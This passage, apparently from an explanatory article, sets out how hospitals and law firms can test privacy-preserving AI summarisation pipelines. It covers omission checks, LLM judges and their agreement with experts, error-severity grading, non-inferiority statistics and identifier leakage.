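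To test the system, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements about 100 patients. On model-written summaries, the software matched the clinicians' final labels for up to 92.7% of sentences, while individual clinicians agreed with each other on 84.7%. But most statements were supported by the notes and easy to agree on. Where at least one clinician thought a statement was unsupported, agreement fell to between 31% and 34%, which is close to chance.

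A tester using this method on a privacy pipeline should compare the restored answer with the original record. If the tester used the altered notes instead, a dose that the pipeline invented while altering them would count as supported. The tester should also restore the names before checking, because de-identification marks left in the notes caused Chung's system to extract some claims badly and mislabel others.

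The method cannot find omissions, since a missing fact leaves no statement to check. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians found 46 omissions and only five invented statements.

### Set questions and lists of facts

One way to find omissions in a summary is to write questions that the record answers, such as "Which medicines should she stop?" and "Who manages her tablets?", and have someone try to answer them from the summary alone. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a version for legal cases by Xu and Ashley, in which a language model writes the questions and compares answers drawn from a human-written summary with answers drawn from a model-written one.

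Questions written from a human summary will miss whatever that summary left out, so a hospital should write them from the record. If a model answers the questions, it may guess. For example, it could infer that a patient with a bleeding ulcer should stop warfarin even if the summary being tested doesn't say so. To catch this, the tester can ask the same questions without the summary and drop those the model still gets right.

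Farzi and colleagues built a prototype that checks summaries of depositions (transcripts of sworn testimony taken before a trial) against a list of facts instead of questions. A language model extracts the key facts, each with the page and line where the witness stated it. It then scores the summary 2 for each fact fully present, 1 for each partly present and 0 for each missing. It also checks whether the summary's own citations support its claims. In one example, a summary mentioned a life insurance policy worth $10 million, but the cited lines gave the amount without mentioning life insurance. The researchers set up the prototype with nine public transcripts and have not yet measured whether it helps lawyers find more errors.

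Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built 500 pairs of medical consultation notes, each with a sound note and a copy containing one error, and asked language models to score both. When the error was an added or altered fact, the models scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs, depending on how the researchers set up the task. When the error was an omission, they did so in 50% to 63% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%.

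The models did better when they first listed the facts in the consultation and then checked the note for each one. But the more sensitive of two such methods caught only 36.9% of the notes with an omission, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of the notes without one. A hospital can use software to draft the list of facts, but a clinician should still check the note against it when a missing fact could cause harm.

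The test also requires deciding which facts belong on the list. Lin and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 past admissions to predict which sentences in the notes doctors would carry over into their own summaries. Their software then checks whether a new summary covers the 100 highest-ranked sentences. In a blinded review of 25 admissions, clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary with this method, against 3.3 when a language model chose the important sentences. Both figures include omissions that only one of the two clinicians thought meaningful.

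### Language models as judges

A language model can also act as a judge, reading the record, the answer and a set of scoring instructions and returning a rating. Several recent studies compared such ratings with people's:

- Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, rated summaries of patients' earlier visits on nine qualities, such as accuracy and thoroughness.
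- Burn, Zwick and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, rated 150 discharge notes that local models had written at a Swiss hospital.
- *CliniCIRCA* (2026) counts errors in summaries of mental health records.
- *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* concerns a narrower task, sorting 1,285 replies to patients' questions about surgery into right and wrong.
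- Bhattacharyya, Kashid and colleagues (2025), in *Nyay-Darpan*, rated summaries of Indian consumer disputes.

| Study | Measure of agreement with people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Croxford and colleagues | Intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect | 0.818 |
| Burn and colleagues | How often judge and physician preferred the same model's note (chance is 50%) | 46% to 58% |
| *CliniCIRCA* | Rank correlation of error counts | 0.768 |
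| *CliniCIRCA* | Intraclass correlation of error counts | 0.105 |
| *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* | Cohen's kappa | 0.852 |
| Bhattacharyya and colleagues | Rank correlation, items graded from 1 to 5 | 0.43 to 0.52 |
| Bhattacharyya and colleagues | Rank correlation, yes-or-no items | 0.70 to 0.86 |

The results vary partly because the tasks differ, and judges did best on narrow questions with a definite answer. The two figures from *CliniCIRCA* differ because the judge ranked the summaries in roughly the right order but reported on average 4.3 more errors per summary than the human annotator upheld. A hospital could use such a judge to decide which summaries to read first, but not to estimate an error rate.

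In the Swiss study, the physicians also agreed poorly with each other, though any two of them still preferred the same model's note 62% to 74% of the time. Croxford and colleagues compared the median rating of seven physicians with the median of seven runs of the judge, which evens out variation between physicians and between runs. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found correlations between LLM judges and experts ranging from 0.40 to 0.94.

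A model judge that agrees with human experts on one quality may not agree with them on another. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five judges with clinicians in which the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. Li and colleagues list known biases of model judges, such as favouring longer answers, fluent but weak reasoning and text from related models. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o marked model-written answers to a Polish legal exam. Although it had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, it scored every answer higher than the examining committee did and overlooked many of the legal weaknesses the committee found.

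The judge also has to read the original record, so if an outside company runs the judge, that company receives everything the pipeline was meant to hide. Croxford's team ran its commercial judges inside the hospital system's own secure cloud. Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough for a hospital to run itself, reached an intraclass correlation of only 0.332, which rose to 0.560 after extra training.

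Pasch and Cha (2025), in *Balancing Privacy and Utility in Personal LLM Writing Tasks*, used only a language model as judge to measure how much anonymisation lowers the quality of replies. They used requests for cover letters, emails and personal introductions, all written by language models. Software replaced names, places and organisations with numbered placeholders and restored them in the replies, which GPT-4o then rated from 1 to 10. The average rating fell from 9.95 to 9.37 for replies by GPT-4o and from 9.76 to 8.41 for replies by Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers summarise this as a loss of roughly one point.

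That point is hard to interpret. The researchers did not compare the ratings with human ratings or test whether the replies contained invented details, and GPT-4o rated its own output in half of the test. A lost point could reflect clumsy phrasing in a cover letter or a wrong dose in a discharge summary. The privacy result, 97% to 99% of entities hidden, counts only the entities that the detector found.

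### Rating errors by severity

Counting errors gives a misspelt street the same weight as a wrong dose, so experts also need to rate how much harm each error could do. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* uses a scale from 0 (no potential for harm) to 7 (potential for death), with 3 for temporary harm and 4 for permanent harm.

Raters need written definitions of each grade. When Fox and colleagues asked two language models how important the same missing details were, the models barely agreed (a kappa of 0.18). With a written rubric, agreement rose to 0.66, although the second comparison used a different pair of models and more details. Two clinicians later applied the rubric to separate sets of findings and gave the same grade as the study in 25 of 32 cases. They were never more than one grade away.

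In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, a study of records for patients with acute poisoning, physicians' own records averaged 1.38 errors each, compared with 2.31 for GPT-5.1 and 2.56 for a DeepSeek model. Requiring a pipeline to make no errors would be a stricter standard than hospitals meet today, so a strict limit makes more sense for severe errors than for all errors.

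### A test for discharge summaries

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) is a good starting point. For each of 292 patients at a Dutch hospital, two clinicians from a pool of eight rated one summary by a physician and one by GPT-4o, in random order and without knowing which was which. The researchers decided in advance how large a difference would matter. Both kinds of summary had a median score of 14 out of 15. For nine patients (3.1%), both clinicians said they would not trust the model's summary, but there was no patient for whom both distrusted the physician's.

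The reviewers did not have the patients' full records, so they could not have noticed a wrong but plausible dose. The model also wrote each summary only once, so it is unknown how much its summaries normally vary. A test of a privacy pipeline needs reviewers who have the full records and a model that writes each summary more than once.

1. The hospital draws 300 records at random from admissions in which a date, a relative or a place affects the patient's care. Examples are a course of antibiotics with an end date, a daughter who manages the tablets, or a move to a care home. It excludes any record that its staff used to adjust the pipeline.
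2. For each record, a clinician lists the facts that the summary must contain and marks those where an error could cause serious harm.
3. The hospital writes down the limits that the pipeline has to meet.
4. Software produces four summaries of each record. The provider's model writes two from the original notes, on separate runs. The pipeline produces the third, and a model on the hospital's own machines writes the fourth from the original notes.
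5. Two clinicians check each summary against the list and the original record, in random order and without knowing how it was made. They rate the severity of each error and decide whether a family doctor could rely on the summary. A third clinician settles disagreements.
6. Other staff try to identify patients from the sanitised text that the pipeline sent to the provider in step 4.

The results apply only to admissions like those the hospital selected. The pipeline would probably do better on other admissions, where the details it hides matter less.

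Step 4 sends original notes to the provider, which the pipeline is meant to prevent. An American hospital can send them under a business associate agreement. Otherwise, it could ask patients for permission or use invented records. It could also run its own model with and without the alteration, but that would show only how much the alteration worsens that model's results.

The clinicians may recognise some of the pipeline's summaries, for example from a leftover placeholder such as [PERSON-2]. The placeholder has to stay in, because the family doctor would see it too. The hospital can ask the clinicians to guess how each summary was made, and treat their ratings with more caution if the guesses are often right.

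### The largest acceptable loss

An ordinary significance test can miss a real loss, so the hospital should use a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the new version is worse by more than a stated amount, called the margin. The new version passes only if the whole confidence interval for the loss lies below the margin.

Suppose the hospital sets a margin of five percentage points in the share of adequate summaries. Clinicians judge 276 of the 300 summaries from the original notes adequate, and 270 of the pipeline's, so the loss is two points. In 12 cases only the summary from the original notes was adequate, and in six cases only the pipeline's was. With b = 12, c = 6 and n = 300, the 95% confidence interval for the loss is

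(b − c) ÷ n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n,

which gives −0.8 to 4.8 points. The pipeline passes. With 100 records and the same proportions (b = 4, c = 2), the interval would be −2.8 to 6.8 points and the pipeline would fail. Neither test would find a significant difference, but only the larger one rules out a loss of five points.

If the two runs on the original notes also differ in 16 cases, eight in each direction, most of the 18 differences between the two versions probably reflect the model's ordinary variation.

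No formula gives the right margin. At a hospital that discharges 12,000 patients a year, a margin of five percentage points allows up to 600 more inadequate summaries a year, and the clinicians have to decide whether the added privacy is worth that. They should set the margin before they see the results, so that they aren't tempted to pick one the pipeline happens to meet.

### How many records rule out severe errors

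If severe errors occur in a share p of summaries, the probability of seeing none in n summaries is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A hospital that finds no severe errors in 300 summaries can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%, but it cannot conclude that the rate is zero. When no severe errors are found, the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ n.

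| Summaries checked | Severe errors found | Highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 2 | 2.1% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.3% |

For the hospital with 12,000 discharges, a rate of 1% would mean 120 summaries a year with a severe error. The table also assumes that the clinicians notice every severe error. If they miss three in ten, the true rate could be as high as about 1.4% even if they find none in 300. The hospital can estimate how many they miss by planting wrong doses in a few extra summaries.

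The rate of severe errors needs an absolute limit as well as a comparison with the rate for unaltered notes. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 1% and 2%, a hospital would have to check roughly 2,300 summaries of altered notes and as many of unaltered notes, which few could do.

### Leakage and the local model

Leakage has to be measured on the same records, because a detector's published recall may not hold elsewhere. On the Texas cancer notes, Palacios and colleagues found that TiDE, an existing tool from Stanford, caught only 75.9% of the identifiers. *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes* (2026) shows the benefit of reporting leakage and usefulness together. Of five language models used to de-identify the notes, GPT-4o leaked the least, while Med-Gemma 27B kept the text most useful for later tasks.

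A language model's rating of how private a text is makes a poor substitute for a real attack. De Faveri, Faggioli and Ferro, in *Comparing LLMs and Traditional Privacy Measures to Evaluate Query Obfuscation Approaches*, found that models' leakage scores for disguised search queries closely followed cosine similarity. But the researchers had instructed the models to consider similarity, and they have not yet compared the scores with people's judgements.

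The invented results below continue the example. The hospital has set a five-point margin for adequacy and a 2% limit on the highest plausible rate of severe errors.

| Version | Adequate summaries, of 300 | Summaries with a severe error | Records sent with an identifier still in them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's model, original notes, first run | 276 | 1 | 300 |
| Provider's model, original notes, second run | 276 | 1 | 300 |
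| Pipeline | 270 | 3 | 18 |
| Local model, original notes | 272 | 1 | 0 |

The pipeline meets the margin for adequacy but not the limit for severe errors, because with three severe errors in 300 summaries, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.6%. The same figure for the local model is 1.6%, which is within the limit. If the local model and the first run differ in 24 cases, 14 against the local model and ten in its favour, the upper end of the interval for the local model's shortfall is 4.5 points, so it passes on adequacy too. It also sends nothing to the provider, so the hospital should choose it. If the local model had written only 240 adequate summaries, the hospital should instead repair the pipeline, starting with the three severe errors. For example, a wrong end date might come from an invented date, and shifting all dates by the same amount could fix it.

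### Contracts and case files

A law firm can use the same design, with lawyers who practise in the relevant jurisdiction as the reviewers. For a lease summary, the list would cover who owes what, the conditions, the sums and the dates. Severe errors would include a wrong deadline and an obligation assigned to the wrong party. The list is easier to write than in a hospital because a lease contains all its terms, whereas a doctor may decide part of the follow-up plan while writing the summary.

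Questions about how the law applies need a different list. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) divides a case into legal issues and checks whether the answer mentions each one and reaches the right conclusion on it. Two groups of Korean lawyers applied these lists to 44 model answers and agreed closely with each other. Strong commercial models also agreed well with the lawyers, but weaker open models did not. A firm that keeps its files in-house may therefore have only a weak model to grade answers.

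Similarity scores would be even less useful. Bhattacharyya and colleagues compared six ways of summarising consumer cases, and all six had a BERTScore between 96.1 and 97.3. But human reviewers found that the share of summaries correctly stating what the customer was claiming ranged from 10% to 85% across the methods.

Few firms have 300 similar documents. If a firm tests 60 leases and finds no severe error, the true rate of severe errors could still plausibly be as high as 4.9%. Checking ten clauses in each lease does not give 600 independent tests, because a single mix-up between landlord and tenant can affect every clause in the same lease. A firm with so few documents should have a lawyer check every summary against the original.

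The unaltered runs are also harder to arrange, because the firm would need the client's consent or a suitable contract with the provider. Testing on published contracts avoids this problem, but the model may have seen them in training, which could hide the damage that the alteration does.

### The objection that this costs too much

Clinicians in Croxford's study took about ten minutes to evaluate a summary. At that rate, two clinicians reading all 1,200 summaries would need a combined 400 hours, plus the time to write the lists of facts. A small hospital could reasonably object to spending that long testing a tool meant to save time. It can reduce the work by testing in stages and stopping as soon as the pipeline fails.

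The first stage uses 30 of the hardest records. For each record, one clinician reads the pipeline's summary and a summary made from the original notes, which takes about ten hours in total. If the pipeline makes severe errors in 10% of such records, this stage has a 96% chance of revealing at least one.

In the second stage, software checks all four versions of the 300 records against the lists of facts. Croxford's judge took 22 seconds and cost about five cents per summary, so checking all 1,200 summaries would cost about $60. The check can expose a setting that ruins many summaries, but it cannot show that the other settings are safe, because the judges in Fox's study missed many omissions.

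Clinicians then read three summaries of each record. They skip the second unaltered run because the software can estimate its variation. One reader would need 150 hours, and a second reader could check a random tenth of the summaries and every suspected severe error. They also have to read the summaries that the software passed, because the severe error calculation includes only summaries that somebody has checked. If the limit is 2%, they can stop at the second severe error, because the pipeline has already failed. With two severe errors in 300, a true rate of 2.1% is still plausible.

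Much of the expense comes only once, because the hospital can reuse the lists of facts whenever the provider changes its model or the detector is updated. Each time, it can repeat the software checks and have a clinician read another 30 summaries. At the Dutch hospital, clinicians must also review and edit the model's text in routine use. They can use the errors found in the test to know what to look for, such as dates that the pipeline tends to get wrong.
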